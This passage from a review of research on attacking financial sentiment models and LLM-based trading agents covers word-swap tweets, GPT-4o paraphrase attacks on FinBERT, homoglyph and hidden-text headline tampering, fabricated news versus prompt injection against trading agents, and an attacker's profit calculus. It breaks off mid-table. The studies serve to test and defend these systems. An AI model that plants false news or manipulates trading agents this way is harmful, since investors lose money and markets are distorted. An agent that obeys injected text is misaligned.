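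The table gives the success rate of attacks that added one tweet with one changed word, counting only the test cases that the model had forecast correctly before the attack.

| Model | Random change | Joint search | Alternating search |
|---|---|---|---|
| StockNet | 4.5% | 16.8% | 11.8% |
| FinGRU | 5.1% | 16.4% | 14.1% |
| FinLSTM | 11.9% | 16.5% | 19.7% |

Random edits changed FinLSTM's forecast almost 12% of the time, so part of the attack's success against it comes from the model's general instability. Deleting a word worked less well than replacing one, and on FinLSTM the attack's deletions did no better than random ones. Allowing more edits helped only a little. The attack on StockNet was much more successful when the altered tweet replaced the original than when it was added alongside it.

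Attacking only correct forecasts makes the result look more damaging than it would be in practice. Xie and colleagues put the accuracy of the best models at about 60%. If an attack reverses 16.8% of the correct forecasts and none of the wrong ones, accuracy falls from 60% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. In practice, the attack would also reverse some wrong forecasts. If it reversed 16.8% of all forecasts, accuracy would fall only to about 57%.

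The dataset also makes the attack easier. It contains 57,533 tweets, or roughly one per stock per day, so a single added tweet could be half of what the model receives that day. Large companies now attract far more tweets than that.

Some of the altered tweets do not keep the original meaning. The method takes its synonyms from a system that groups words used in similar contexts, even if their meanings differ. One published example replaces "Buy" with "unsettled" in a list of recommended shares, and another replaces "moment" with "playday". A model that becomes less optimistic when a recommendation to buy disappears has arguably not made a mistake. Most of the ten published examples are promotional posts or lists of ticker symbols, which contain little information about any company. A stricter filter might have removed them.

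Xie and colleagues also simulated an investor who starts with $10,000, buys every stock that StockNet predicts will rise, and sells it the next day. The investor ended with about 75% of the starting money without the attack and 43% with it, a further loss of $3,200. Because the strategy lost money even without the attack, few investors would have kept using it, and the simulation is a poor guide to what a profitable fund would lose.

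Dakuo Wang, one of the paper's authors, said in IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet* that a manipulator doesn't need access to an investor's model or data. The paper's experiments don't test that claim, because both searches use the attacked model's gradients. A more realistic test would build the tweets on one model and count how often they fool another.

Rizvani and colleagues mention an earlier, unpublished study of such attacks, *On the Robustness of Sentiment Analysis for Stock Price Forecasting* (Deza, Rowat and Papernot, 2020), which examined systems that use tweets but not large language models. A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Interpretability in Safety-Critical Financial Trading Systems* (Deza, Travers and colleagues, 2021), changes the sentiment score instead of the words. It uses gradients to find changes in sentiment or market variables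 that alter a model's forecasts, and follows the effects through to the trades. This can show a fund how sensitive its strategy is to sentiment, but an attacker would still have to write a tweet that produces the required score.

### Rewording bad news

A company can get a better sentiment score for bad news by wording it differently. Leippold (2023), in *Sentiment spin*, notes that companies already adapt their disclosures to automated readers, and tests how easily they could mislead one. The main target was the dictionary method, which scores a text by looking for words on lists of positive and negative terms. Financial researchers still use it widely because it is easy to understand, but it misses a loss if the sentence reporting it contains no listed words.

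Leippold used GPT-3, an early large language model, to reword sentences from the Financial PhraseBank, a collection of financial news sentences that people have labelled positive, negative or neutral. The rewording fooled the dictionary method for close to 99% of the negative sentences. Models based on BERT, which use a word's context, remained robust to the rewording.

A stronger language model changed that conclusion. In *Battle of Transformers* (2024), Turetken and Leippold used GPT-4o to attack FinBERT and FinGPT, another model trained for finance. A review by tommijohnsen, *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, describes the version published in 2026. GPT-4o writes 25 paraphrases $x'$ of each sentence $x$, and the method ranks them by

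$$\frac{\operatorname{sim}_{\text{GPT-4o}}(x,x')}{\operatorname{sim}_{\text{target}}(x,x')} .$$

Each similarity measures how close one model's internal representations of the two sentences are. A high ratio means that the paraphrase is close to the original for GPT-4o but far from it for the target model. GPT-4o then checks that the sentiment is unchanged, and the attack tries the three best candidates.

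On the Financial PhraseBank, the attack lowered FinBERT's accuracy from 97.2% to 71.0% and FinGPT's from 99.2% to 78.5%. The initial accuracies are high because the models had trained on these sentences. On two datasets new to the models, the attack changed FinBERT's label for 54% and 50% of the attacked sentences, compared with 30% on the PhraseBank. These rates depend on GPT-4o's classification of which paraphrases keep the original sentiment.

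The review calls the attack black-box, while the working paper's abstract calls it white-box. The attack needs the target model's internal representation of each sentence, but not its gradients. Anyone can obtain those representations from FinBERT, which is public, but not from a fund's private model.

The errors suggest that both models rely heavily on individual words. A net loss that "narrowed" and one that "fell" are both good news, yet FinBERT labelled the second negative. The models often missed an improvement when the sentence gave the earlier and later figures without a word such as "rose". *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis* (2026) notes that financial writing follows highly standardised templates, which may be why a model can do well on ordinary text by learning the usual phrases.

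The effect on a trader depends on which wrong label the model gives. FinGPT mostly changed positive sentences to neutral, while FinBERT more often changed them to negative. In the trading system described above, a neutral score removes a reason to buy, but a negative one could turn a purchase into a short sale.

### Adding a misleading passage

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models*, keep the original sentence and append new text to it. Their white-box method, ChameleonAttack, first searches for a string of words that makes the model give the wrong label, then uses another language model to turn that string into fluent English.

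The search starts with a weighted mixture of every word in the vocabulary at each position in the added text. The researchers prove that the best mixture is always at least as effective as the best real text, because a real word is a mixture with all its weight on one entry. This doesn't guarantee that real words will work nearly as well. The finished attack succeeded 72.8% of the time when the researchers took the word with the most weight at each position, and 92.5% of the time when they gradually forced each mixture towards a single word during the search.

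Those figures and the ones below are for FinBERT on the Financial PhraseBank. Success is the share of all texts in the dataset on which the attack worked. Naturalness is a language model's rating from 1 to 5, and similarity measures how close the numerical representations of the original and altered texts are.

| Version | Success | Naturalness | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 92.5% | 4.5 | 0.85 |
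| Without the rewriting stage | 93.1% | 1.3 | 0.25 |
| Random search, then rewriting | 12.3% | 3.9 | 0.65 |

The rewriting stage makes the text far more natural and barely lowers the success rate. The paper's best result, 93.4%, was on positive tweets. Replacing words with synonyms is much less effective against these models. TextFooler, an older method that does this, succeeded on 6% to 9% of texts against FinBERT.

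It is doubtful that the added passage preserves the meaning. Adding a sentence about rising costs to a report of higher sales may leave the text similar overall, but a careful reader might judge it less positive, and then the model's new label would be right. A similarity of 0.85 can't rule this out. A language model rather than human readers rated how natural the texts were.

Liu and colleagues also attacked three financial agents built on open models. The accuracy of one, FinRobot running on Qwen3-8B, fell from 89% to 36%. They report this 53-point fall as an attack success rate, so it isn't comparable with the 92.5% for FinBERT.

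None of these tests measures a stock price forecast or a trade, despite the paper's title. Siala, Khanfir and Papadakis (2026), in *Impact of LLMs news Sentiment Analysis on Stock Price Movement Prediction*, observe that earlier research has mostly assessed sentiment models and price predictors separately. A wrong label matters to a trader only if it still has an effect after it is averaged with other news and with the price signal.

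### Headlines that look the same to people

Rizvani and colleagues traced the effect of altered headlines through to trades. Their attacks exploit the difference between what a person sees on a screen and what a program receives. A computer stores each letter as a number, and the Latin and Cyrillic letters that look like "A" have different numbers. If an attacker replaces letters in a company's name with Cyrillic look-alikes, readers notice nothing, but the model receives different numbers and may fail to recognise the company. In that case, the headline isn't counted in the company's sentiment score.

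The second attack adds hidden text to a web page. A browser follows the page's formatting instructions and doesn't display the text, but a program that extracts all the text on the page passes it to the model. The researchers added a short phrase about losses and layoffs to make any headline seem negative.

Both are replacing attacks, because the attacker has to alter the headline itself. The assumed attacker is a rogue editor, an intruder between the publisher and the fund, or, less plausibly, someone at a news vendor. The attacker knows one company in the portfolio but not the models' parameters, and alters all the headlines about that company on a single day.

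Of the nine headlines about Nvidia on 1 August 2024, for example, FinBERT normally matched eight to the company, but with look-alike letters it matched none. The hidden phrase lowered the average sentiment of the nine from 0.50 to −0.89, which would lower the seven-day average by about 0.20. By comparison, a predicted price rise of 2% counts as only 0.02 in the price signal before weighting. The false scores stay in the average for a week, so an attack on one day can affect several days of trading.

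Across the whole period, when headlines contained look-alike letters, FinBERT failed to match 5,957 of 6,012, or 99.1%. Without an attack, it failed on about 10%. The hidden phrase reversed the sentiment of 65.6% of headlines, though the paper's introduction gives the figure as 67%. The phrase can't reverse a headline that is already negative, so it may have worked on nearly all the others. In the Nvidia example, it reversed all seven positive headlines.

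The researchers then put nine other language models in FinBERT's place.

| Model | Return without attack | Headlines matched, normal | Headlines matched, look-alike letters | Sentiment reversed by hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinLLaMA | 19.5% | 90.9% | 11.2% | 85.0% |
| FinBERT | 19.2% | 90.0% | 0.9% | 65.6% |
| FinGPT | 17.0% | 93.2% | 12.8% | 84.0% |
| o3 | 16.8% | 96.7% | 88.4% | 40.0% |
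| o3 Pro | 16.5% | 95.0% | 46.4% | 86.4% |
| GPT-4o | 16.3% | 94.9% | 36.0% | 45.0% |
| 4o-mini-high | 16.1% | 94.4% | 35.7% | 80.7% |
| 4o-mini | 15.9% | 89.4% | 14.1% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5 | 15.8% | 94.5% | 50.0% | 43.0% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 15.2% | 91.3% | 12.1% | 86.0% |

The three models trained for finance were among the easiest to fool, although two of them earned the highest returns when not under attack. The researchers attribute o3's resistance to its ability to reason about the text and recognise the Cyrillic letters. That explanation doesn't fit o3 Pro, a version of the same model that reasons for longer but matched barely half as many of the altered headlines. The newest model tested was GPT-5, so the results provide little evidence about current models.

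### What a day of altered headlines cost

Rizvani and colleagues ran a separate backtest for every company and day with at least one headline, and compared each backtest's return with the normal 14-month return of 19.22%. The abstract refers to annual returns, but the losses are reductions in cumulative return over the 14 months.

| Result with FinBERT | Look-alike letters | Hidden text |
|---|---|---|
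| Average change in return (points) | −3.67 | −3.18 |
| Worst case (points) | −17.70 | −17.70 |

The simulated fund started with $1 million, and an average attack with look-alike letters costs it $36,700. Its owners may not suspect anything, because the fund usually still makes a profit. The worst case for both attacks was Tesla on 28 February 2024. But altering the Nvidia headlines with look-alike letters one day later would have raised the fund's return by 4.58 points, so an attacker can't rely on causing a loss.

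These losses are large for a change to one company's news on one day. Reading the news about all ten companies for 14 months added only 11.3 points to the return, and the average attack with look-alike letters removed about a third of that. The researchers explain that one wrong trade changes how the fund divides its money, which affects every later trade.

If so, the backtest must also be very sensitive to ordinary faults. The look-alike letters only make headlines go missing, which a broken connection could also do. The normal return of 19.22% may partly reflect a lucky sequence of trades, in which case almost any disturbance would tend to lower it. Deleting random headlines from several days and companies, and repeating the test over other periods, would help separate the effect of the attack from luck.

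The trading results for the other nine models need more caution. For each model, the reported share of days on which look-alike letters affected trading equals the fall in the share of headlines matched, to the nearest tenth of a percentage point. These are different quantities, because a day can have many headlines and failing to match one doesn't always change a trade. The paper does not explain why the figures are equal, so the headline-level results are a safer basis for comparing the models.

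Whether such headlines would reach a real fund's model depends on the software that collects them. The researchers tested four popular web-scraping libraries and found that only one removed hidden text and none converted look-alike letters by default. A simple filter that restored the Latin letters stopped the first attack completely, but an attacker could choose other symbols. In the survey, 24 of the 27 professionals considered it somewhat or very realistic that manipulated news could mislead a model into a wrong trade. However, the researchers had contacted participants privately, and fewer than a third of the 83 people they invited gave usable answers.

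## False news aimed at trading agents built on language models

In the system that Rizvani and colleagues attacked, a language model scored headlines and a fixed rule decided whether to trade. In a trading agent, the language model chooses the trade, so a false story only has to change one of the model's answers instead of outweighing a week of other sentiment scores.

### How an agent turns news into an order

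Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, built a small agent from about 130 lines of code and a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model. The program gives the model a stock's recent prices, a set of technical indicators, the agent's holdings and available money, and the latest news. The model's instructions are to follow trends and hold one position at a time. It returns an action (buy, sell or hold), a number of shares, and two exit prices, one for taking a profit and one for limiting a loss:

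$$\pi(m,x)=(\alpha,\,q,\,tp,\,sl).$$

Here $m$ is the market data and $x$ is the text. The attacker can add to $x$ and change nothing else.

Other agents split the work into stages. An agent in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) first sorts headlines by type of event, notes whether they report a new fact, and names the line of the company's accounts that would change if the news were true. A later step buys, sells short or passes. The first step works out what the news would mean, not whether it is true. Models also differ in how readily they trade. In one set of runs, GPT-5.6 Luna made 91 trades, all purchases, while Gemini 3.5 Flash made 284, including 39 short sales.

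Larger agents store news and search it before each decision, so a false story can affect a trade only if the search returns it.

### How widely people use these agents

Robinhood, a US retail broker, began letting customers connect outside AI agents to their accounts in 2026, and Interactive Brokers and Public.com followed. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a Robinhood figure of more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September. The figure doesn't show how much money the agents control, how often they trade or how many read news. Professional use is harder to measure, because firms have good reason to keep a profitable agent secret.

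Regulation of AI trading agents lags behind their use. In June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the US securities regulator 13 questions about these agents, including whether they make correlated decisions. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* that the model-risk guidance US bank regulators issued in April 2026 excludes agentic AI.

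### False evidence compared with malicious instructions

Information injection gives an agent false news to act on without changing its task, whereas prompt injection is meant to make the agent abandon its task, for example by telling it to ignore its earlier instructions. An agent that sells after reading about a fraud that never happened is still doing what its owner asked. A filter that looks for commands in the text will miss this attack because the false news contains no commands.

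Wang and Saxena compared the two on 15 US stocks. They wrote 25 false items, five for each of five techniques, and 20 prompt injections, then ran each one ten times per stock. Including further tests, the study covers about 10,000 decisions. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the action or the number of shares.

| Type of added text | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| **Information injection, all** | **61.7%** |
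| One concrete false event | 79.1% |
| False technical indicators | 64.8% |
| Several sources that appear to agree | 61.6% |
| One-sided selection of evidence | 52.5% |
| Vague claim about sentiment | 50.7% |
| **Prompt injection, all** | **13.8%** |
| False claim of authority | 22.8% |
| Replacement instructions | 16.9% |
| Attempt to bypass trading rules | 8.9% |
| Attempt to misuse tools | 6.7% |

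The agent has no tools, so the last type of attack could not work as intended. Excluding it raises the prompt injection rate to 16.2%. The information injections with one-sided evidence are also partly prompt injections, because they instruct the agent to decide on that evidence alone. Excluding them raises the information injection rate to about 64%. Neither exclusion changes the conclusion. However, the prompt injections were fixed texts not optimised against this agent, and a skilled attacker might do better than 14%.

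The effective sample is smaller than 10,000 decisions. The main comparison uses one trading day, and the ten repetitions of each case probably gave almost identical results. Lumentum, Micron and Sandisk each had a success rate of exactly 40.0%, as would happen if ten of the 25 items worked every time and the other 15 never did. The 3,750 information injection runs are therefore closer to 375 separate cases.

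Some of the effect may come from adding any text at all. With no added text, the agent repeated its normal decision in all 150 test runs. Wang and Saxena acknowledge that this rules out random variation but not the effect of an extra block of text. On Apple, false information changed 74.4% of decisions and prompt injection changed none, so the content must matter. On Amazon, false information changed 87.2% and prompt injection changed 51.5%. The agent's decision on Amazon may have been so finely balanced that many kinds of added text would have changed it.

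### What the success rate counts

For one false item and one stock, Wang and Saxena calculate the success rate over $R$ runs as

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\mathbf 1\big[(\alpha_r,q_r)\ne(\alpha_0,q_0)\big],$$

where $\alpha_0$ and $q_0$ are the action and quantity without an attack. This is an untargeted measure, so it also counts changes that the attacker did not want. In practice there were few of these. A separate test used 22 false events, each with an intended direction. The decision changed in 543 of 990 runs, or 55%, and in 474 of those the agent took exactly the action the attacker intended. The targeted success rate is therefore 48% of all runs. In another 60 runs, bad news cancelled a planned purchase without causing a sale, which an attacker might also find useful. Only nine changes went the wrong way.

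Changes in order quantity alone account for only about 5% of successes in the main comparison, and each was at least 67 shares.

The measure also misses some effects. If the agent already plans to buy, false good news counts as a success only if it changes the size of the order. The measure excludes exit prices too, although a false story could change when the agent later sells. When the agent already owned a stock, it normally decided to sell, and none of the attacks tested changed that. Wang and Saxena don't take this 0% success rate as evidence that existing holdings are safe, because an attack meant to cause a sale would have had nothing to change.

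### The agent's lean, the stock and the event

The effect of false technical indicators depended heavily on what the agent was about to do. They changed 91% of decisions on the ten stocks it would otherwise have held off trading, but only 12% on the five it was about to buy. Wang and Saxena explain that false indicators can create a reason to trade but can't overturn a purchase that the real indicators support. Another, simpler reason is that the false indicators were favourable, so an agent that was about to buy was already doing what they suggested. Concrete false events changed 69% of decisions in the first group and 100% in the second.

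The rate also varied more between stocks than between techniques, from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon. The agent's lean explains part of that range, but not the gap between those two stocks, since it would have held off trading either one. A test of 15 stocks on one day is too small to separate the effects of the company, its industry and its recent price pattern.

The owner's instructions to the agent also affect how often attacks succeed. In a test on five stocks, the average success rate was 70% when the agent was instructed to trade aggressively and 28% when it was instructed to be conservative. The conservative instructions blocked every attack on the three stocks the agent would have left alone, but gave no protection on the two it was about to buy.

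On average, false regulatory and legal news changed 67% of decisions, false news about executives, insiders or short-sellers changed 64%, and vague market narratives changed 26%. The rates varied widely within each type of event.

| Favourable false event | Decisions changed | Unfavourable false event | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings above expectations | 71% | Earnings below expectations | 22% |
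| Friendly takeover | 78% | Regulators block a merger | 40% |
| Share buyback | 67% | Dividend cut | 42% |
| Drug approval | 80% | Drug rejection | 71% |

Good news did better in every pair, probably because the agent usually held no shares and had no plan to buy any. Good news gave it a reason to buy, while moderately bad news gave it another reason to do nothing. Bad news might do better against an agent with a large portfolio.

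### Sources, urgency and competing news

Two false news items, one about a chief executive's arrest and one about a finance chief's resignation over false accounts, changed the decision on all 15 stocks in every run. Wang and Saxena then varied the wording. Removing either the apparent source or the signs of urgency from the arrest story cut its success rate from 100% to 0%. Describing a claim as unconfirmed cut the success rate by 60% to 80%.

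Wang and Saxena conclude that the agent responds more to signs of credibility than to the claim itself. The evidence is narrow, since they tested each story on a single stock with five runs per version. Some of their edits also removed more than style. One version cut a reference to a halt in trading, a fact that would make an arrest more believable. A careful human reader would also give more weight to a report with a source. The agent's weakness is that it doesn't check that the source exists. Forecasting models may behave differently, as Wang and Saxena cite a study by Lu and Zhang in which changing the claimed publisher made no difference.

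The agent checked which company a story was about. When a story named a company other than the one being traded, the agent changed only 7% of its decisions, and most of those decisions involved related technology firms.

In tests on three stocks, the attack succeeded every time, even when the false item appeared among 240 other headlines; the smallest number was 12. One text among 241 would have almost no effect on a simple average of sentiment scores, but a language model can base its whole decision on the most dramatic item. However, the other headlines were general market commentary, and none contradicted the false story. Including genuine reports that denied it would make the test harder.

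### Results for different language models

Wang and Saxena repeated five of the strongest attacks on two larger OpenAI models, using five stocks. In both this test and the main comparison, they put the false item at the end of the input, under a label marking it as adversarial.

| Model | Concrete false events | False indicators | All five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 20% | 65% |
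| GPT-4o | 93% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 60% | 45% |

GPT-5, which reasons at length before it answers, was no safer overall than GPT-4o, but it failed on different attacks. It ignored false events about two stocks it would not have traded anyway and often acted on those about the other three. Some of the changes in its decisions may be random. The researchers could not turn down the randomness in GPT-5's answers, so they used the most common of three normal decisions as the baseline. They checked for random variation only in the original agent.

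No attacker would add a label to the false item, so in a further test the researchers put it at the top of the news as an ordinary headline. They used three stocks and the 12 false events that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini, and counted only changes in the agent's action.

| Model | Labelled | Unlabelled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
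| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 seemed immune to the false news item when it was labelled, but not when the label was removed. The unlabelled item also appeared at the beginning of the news instead of the end, so the label may not explain the whole difference. GPT-5's 45% comes from the labelled test, and its rate for unlabelled headlines could be higher.

None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026. Wang and Saxena argue that cheap, fast models are the realistic choice for a retail trader, because slower ones cost more and may answer after the price has moved. Their argument is reasonable for news that affects prices within seconds, but less so for an agent like theirs, which trades once a day.

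Newer models still act on false news. In their earlier paper, Wang and Saxena gave GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash a false headline about a stock the agent owned. All three sold the entire position. They did the same after reading the false press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes in 2000.

The most detailed recent test, *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026), covers forecasts, not trades. The researchers asked models to predict stock returns over one or more days and placed one invented news article first among five passages. The article contained no instructions, price or forecast. They then counted how often a forecast switched from the opposite direction to the one the attacker wanted.

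| Model | Opposing stock forecasts reversed |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 | 87% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% |

Running the forecast again reversed about 17% of opposing forecasts, so most of the effect is real. Zhang and Stadie also tried a genuine article in the same position, which changed 22% of decisions, compared with 64% for the invented one. This is strong evidence that the forecasts moved because of the false claim and not just because a new document was present. Zhang and Stadie describe the models they tested as frontier models, though several of the companies behind them have released stronger ones.

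These figures assume that the model reads the article. When five simple systems searched a news archive themselves, four found the invented article in 2% to 4% of runs and the fifth in 15%. Running many searches per question makes a forecaster better informed but also more likely to find false news. Rebuilt versions of two leading forecasting systems that search this way found the article in 88% and 90% of runs, and reversed 33% and 41% of opposing forecasts.

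In another test, Zhang and Stadie planted two invented articles that pointed in opposite directions. They expected the models to become less certain, but the models gave confident forecasts that followed one article or the other.

### Why better reasoning can't confirm an outside event

A model can catch a false statement if something else in its input contradicts it. When GPT-4o received false technical indicators alongside the real ones, it ignored the false ones every time. But nothing in the input contradicts a false report that an executive was arrested last night, and the model's training data can't contradict it either, because they end before the supposed event.

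The difficulty is easiest to see in terms of odds. For a report with text $x$,

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid x)}{P(\text{false}\mid x)}=\frac{P(x\mid\text{true})}{P(x\mid\text{false})}\times\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} .$$

If an attacker writes exactly what a real reporter would have written, the first fraction on the right equals 1, and no analysis of the text can show whether the event happened. The model can then rely only on the second fraction, which depends on how often reports of this kind turn out to be true.

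Trading on a doubtful report can still be sensible. Suppose, as an invented example, that one in four doubtful reports is true, and that an agent selling short gains 8% if the report is true and loses 1% if it is false. The agent gains 1.25% on average. If false reports become easy to fabricate and the share of true ones falls to one in 20, the same trade loses 0.55% on average. The agent therefore needs to know how common false reports are, and an attacker can change that by fabricating more of them.

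Zhang and Stadie tested whether models could spot the invented articles. Shown one passage at a time, four models flagged 98% of the invented articles as false, but they also flagged 46% of the genuine ones. When told that exactly one of five passages was invented, they picked the right one 94% of the time. The models must therefore have been able to detect some difference between invented and real news, but not clearly enough to judge a single article. When making a forecast, they rarely questioned whether the news was real. With a single search, 95% of the written explanations relied on the invented event and 6% doubted it.

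Reasoning ability doesn't fully explain how well an agent resists false information. False indicators changed 60% of GPT-5's decisions, even though it should have been at least as good as GPT-4o at noticing contradictory indicators. Access to outside sources also matters, because an agent that can look up a company's official filings can check a report against them. Better reasoning might help the agent decide when to check, but it still needs a source other than the original report to confirm the claim.

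### Editing real news and learning from the results

In the studies above, the attacker invents a story once and adds it to the news. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedTrader*, instead start from real news and alter it repeatedly in response to an agent's behaviour. Their program might reverse the direction of a story, change its figures, give a different cause, or attach the news to the wrong company. A second program discards versions that stray too far from the original or look false to a detector. If a type of edit has already changed $h$ decisions, the program gives it the weight

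$$w=1+\alpha h$$

when choosing the next edit, where $\alpha$ controls how quickly it favours past successes.

Ren and colleagues tested the attack on 60 days of Bitcoin trading in March and April 2023. False items made up 69% of the news the agent retrieved, and 26.67% of its decisions changed. They describe the 69% as the share of false items that reached the agent's decision, but their formula divides by all the items retrieved, true and false. The program tries to make one false version of every real story, so up to half of the available news could be false before the agent searches, a share that a single public post could not produce.

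The 26.67% is 16 of 60 decisions. The best competing method changed 13, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The attack also adds text to the agent's instructions to encourage biases such as overconfidence, which someone who can only publish news could not do. Without that text, the attack changed 14 decisions.

Changing the agent's decisions did not reliably reduce its returns. The agent returned 23.5% without an attack, 22.3% under this one, and between 40% and 53% under the three competing attacks. Bitcoin's price moved enough in those two months that a few different trades could easily outweigh the harm from bad information.

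### Tampering with tools and records

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested attackers with much deeper access. Its two agents traded about 100 large US technology and other growth stocks over one October, starting with $5,000 and paying no fees. One agent could choose its own tools and steps, while the other followed a fixed sequence. The table gives their returns for the month.

| Condition | Flexible agent | Fixed-sequence agent |
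|---|---|---|
| No attack | 7.81% | 0.91% or 0.99% |
| Genuine news added | 11.59% | – |
| False news | 5.26% | 5.83% |
| Altered instructions | 0.89% | 0.57% |
| False trades added to records | 1.88% | −0.17% |
| False report of current holdings | 9.83% | −61.02% |

Misreporting the agents' holdings caused the most damage. False reports always showed the fixed-sequence agent that it still owned a stock, so it kept selling and built up a huge short position while prices rose. The flexible agent was shown that it owned none, and it kept buying. It earned more than it did without the attack, but only because the stock went up, so its return alone would suggest that the attack had helped it.

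False news had a less certain effect. The flexible agent earned less than half as much with false news as with genuine news. The fixed-sequence agent earned 5.83% with false news. Yan and colleagues describe this as close to its normal result, but in their other tests it earned about 1% without an attack. The one-month test is too short to tell whether false news improved its trading or its results just varied from run to run.

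They also took control of the tool that supplied prices to the flexible agent. After a false crash, the agent spent 78% of its cash on Microsoft and Apple shares. It sold them after a false rebound, but the next day it acted as if it still owned the Apple shares. The false data led the agent to make a mistake about its own trades, and that mistake continued after the deception had ended.

The experiment with altered instructions is consistent with the 14% success rate for prompt injection because the two tested different attacks. Yan and colleagues rewrote the agent's main instructions, and someone who can do that has little need for false news. In Wang and Saxena's attacks, the agent still had its original instructions.

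### Changing how market data look

An attacker may not even need a false event. Lee and Park (2026), in *Market Signal Injection*, studied agents that set the price of a firm's product, so their results don't directly concern share trading. They changed how the agent's data were written, for example by giving a price in cents instead of dollars, changed the order in which competitors appeared, or added a sentence of market commentary. They measured the effect on an index of the firms' average profits:

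$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^{N}}{\pi^{M}-\pi^{N}} .$$

In this formula, $\bar\pi$ is the average profit, $\pi^N$ is the profit under ordinary competition and $\pi^M$ is the profit if the firms jointly set the most profitable price. An attack succeeded if it moved the index by more than 0.5 in either direction.

A sentence about weakening demand had the largest effect. With two firms, it moved the index by about 2.5 for GPT-4o and 1.1 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Neutral sentences in the same place had much less effect in the three smaller models that Lee and Park checked, so the meaning of the commentary mattered. But the commentary changes more than the presentation, because it makes a claim about demand. Lee and Park treat that claim as uninformative only because demand in their simulation was fixed and the agent already had the figures, whereas in a real market it might be worth heeding.

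The evidence on format and order alone is weaker. Listing competitors by price moved GPT-4o's index by 0.67, which counts as a success. But the index normally varied by about 0.5 between runs, and each version had only five runs.

### Why the rates can't be ranked

These studies give attackers different powers and measure different outcomes, so their results don't show that invented articles are three times as effective as edited news.

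| Study | What the attacker changes | What the result measures | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | One added item | Any change of action or quantity, out of all runs | 62% |
| Zhang and Stadie | One article, placed first | Forecasts moved to the attacker's side, out of those that opposed it | 75% to 97% |
| Liu and colleagues | Many edited stories and the agent's instructions | Any changed decision, out of 60 | 27% |
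| Yan and colleagues | News, tools, instructions or records | Return and risk over one month | 61% loss in the worst case |
| Lee and Park | Format, order or commentary | Change in a profit index | 2.5 for GPT-4o with negative commentary |

Wang and Saxena's 62% is closest to Zhang and Stadie's finding that an invented article changed 64% of forecasts. Both figures count any change, though Wang and Saxena measured changes in orders rather than forecasts. Zhang and Stadie also found that a genuine article would have changed 22% of forecasts. Wang and Saxena have no such figure, so part of their 62% may reflect how readily the agent responds to any news.

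## Who profits from an attack, and what it costs

To profit from changing a model's trading decision, an attacker needs a position that gains when the model trades, or some other way to benefit from its mistake. Most of the experiments described so far do not cover how the attacker would profit, so evidence about profit comes mainly from economic models and a few real cases.

### Forecast error, loss and profit

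Forecast error, the victim's trading loss and the attacker's profit are separate quantities, and one can be large while the others are small. In Byrd's simulation, the program that learned to spoof kept only 2.4% of what its victims lost. In tests by Yan and colleagues, one agent earned more when attacked than when not attacked.

An attacker who wants money has to weigh the gain against the costs and the risk:

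$$E=G-C-\rho P .$$

$G$ is the expected gain on a position the attacker took before the attack, and $C$ is the cost of trading and of reaching the victim's data. The authorities catch the attacker with probability $\rho$ and impose a penalty $P$, which includes any profit they confiscate. The attack breaks even when $\rho=(G-C)/P$.

The expense and difficulty of an attack depend on which data the attacker falsifies. Wang and Saxena estimate that a language model can write a false news item for less than a cent. False orders tie up capital and may be executed by accident. Altering a price feed requires a break-in or an accomplice.

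### How far a fooled model moves the price

The attacker's gain usually depends on how far the victim's orders move the price. Economists often start from a model that Albert Kyle published in 1985. In it, one trader knows what a share is worth, others trade for unrelated reasons, and a market maker sees only the total of their orders. Heavy buying might come from the informed trader, so the market maker raises the price in proportion to it:

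$$S=S_0+\lambda y,\qquad \lambda=\frac{\sigma_v}{2\sigma_u} .$$

Here $S_0$ is the starting price, $y$ is the number of shares bought minus the number sold, $\sigma_v$ is the uncertainty about the share's value, and $\sigma_u$ is the typical size of uninformed trading. The market maker can't tell that an order comes from a fooled model, so the order moves the price as much as an informed one would.

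Suppose the uncertainty is $2 and the uninformed trading is 100,000 shares. Every 1,000 shares bought then raise the price by 1 cent. An attacker buys 2,000 shares, false news makes several models buy 5,000, and the attacker sells. The attacker's own purchase and sale move the price by 2 cents in opposite directions and cancel out. The models' orders add 5 cents, which is worth $100 on 2,000 shares. In general, if the attacker holds $X$ shares and the models buy $Y$, the gain is

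$$G=\lambda XY .$$

If no model is fooled, $Y$ and the gain are both zero. With this linear rule, a trader can't profit just by pushing the price up and then selling.

A 2-cent spread would take $40 of the attacker's $100. The models pay on average 4.5 cents more than the original price. If the price later returns to that level, they lose $225, of which the attacker receives $100 before costs and other traders receive $125. If genuine good news arrives instead, the models may lose nothing, but the attacker still makes the $100.

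### What one false story is worth

Wang and Saxena tested false news on their trading agent in a simulation using two months of recorded prices. The agent had $10,000 and could borrow another $10,000. When a false item made it buy, it bought about $16,000 of shares. A single item still hardly changed the final account value, because ordinary price movements mattered much more than one forced trade. The account ended on average $30 higher after one false favourable story and $125 higher after one false unfavourable story.

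They then repeated the false news throughout the period. The table gives the change in the final value of the account.

| Stock | Repeated good news | Repeated bad news |
|---|---|---|
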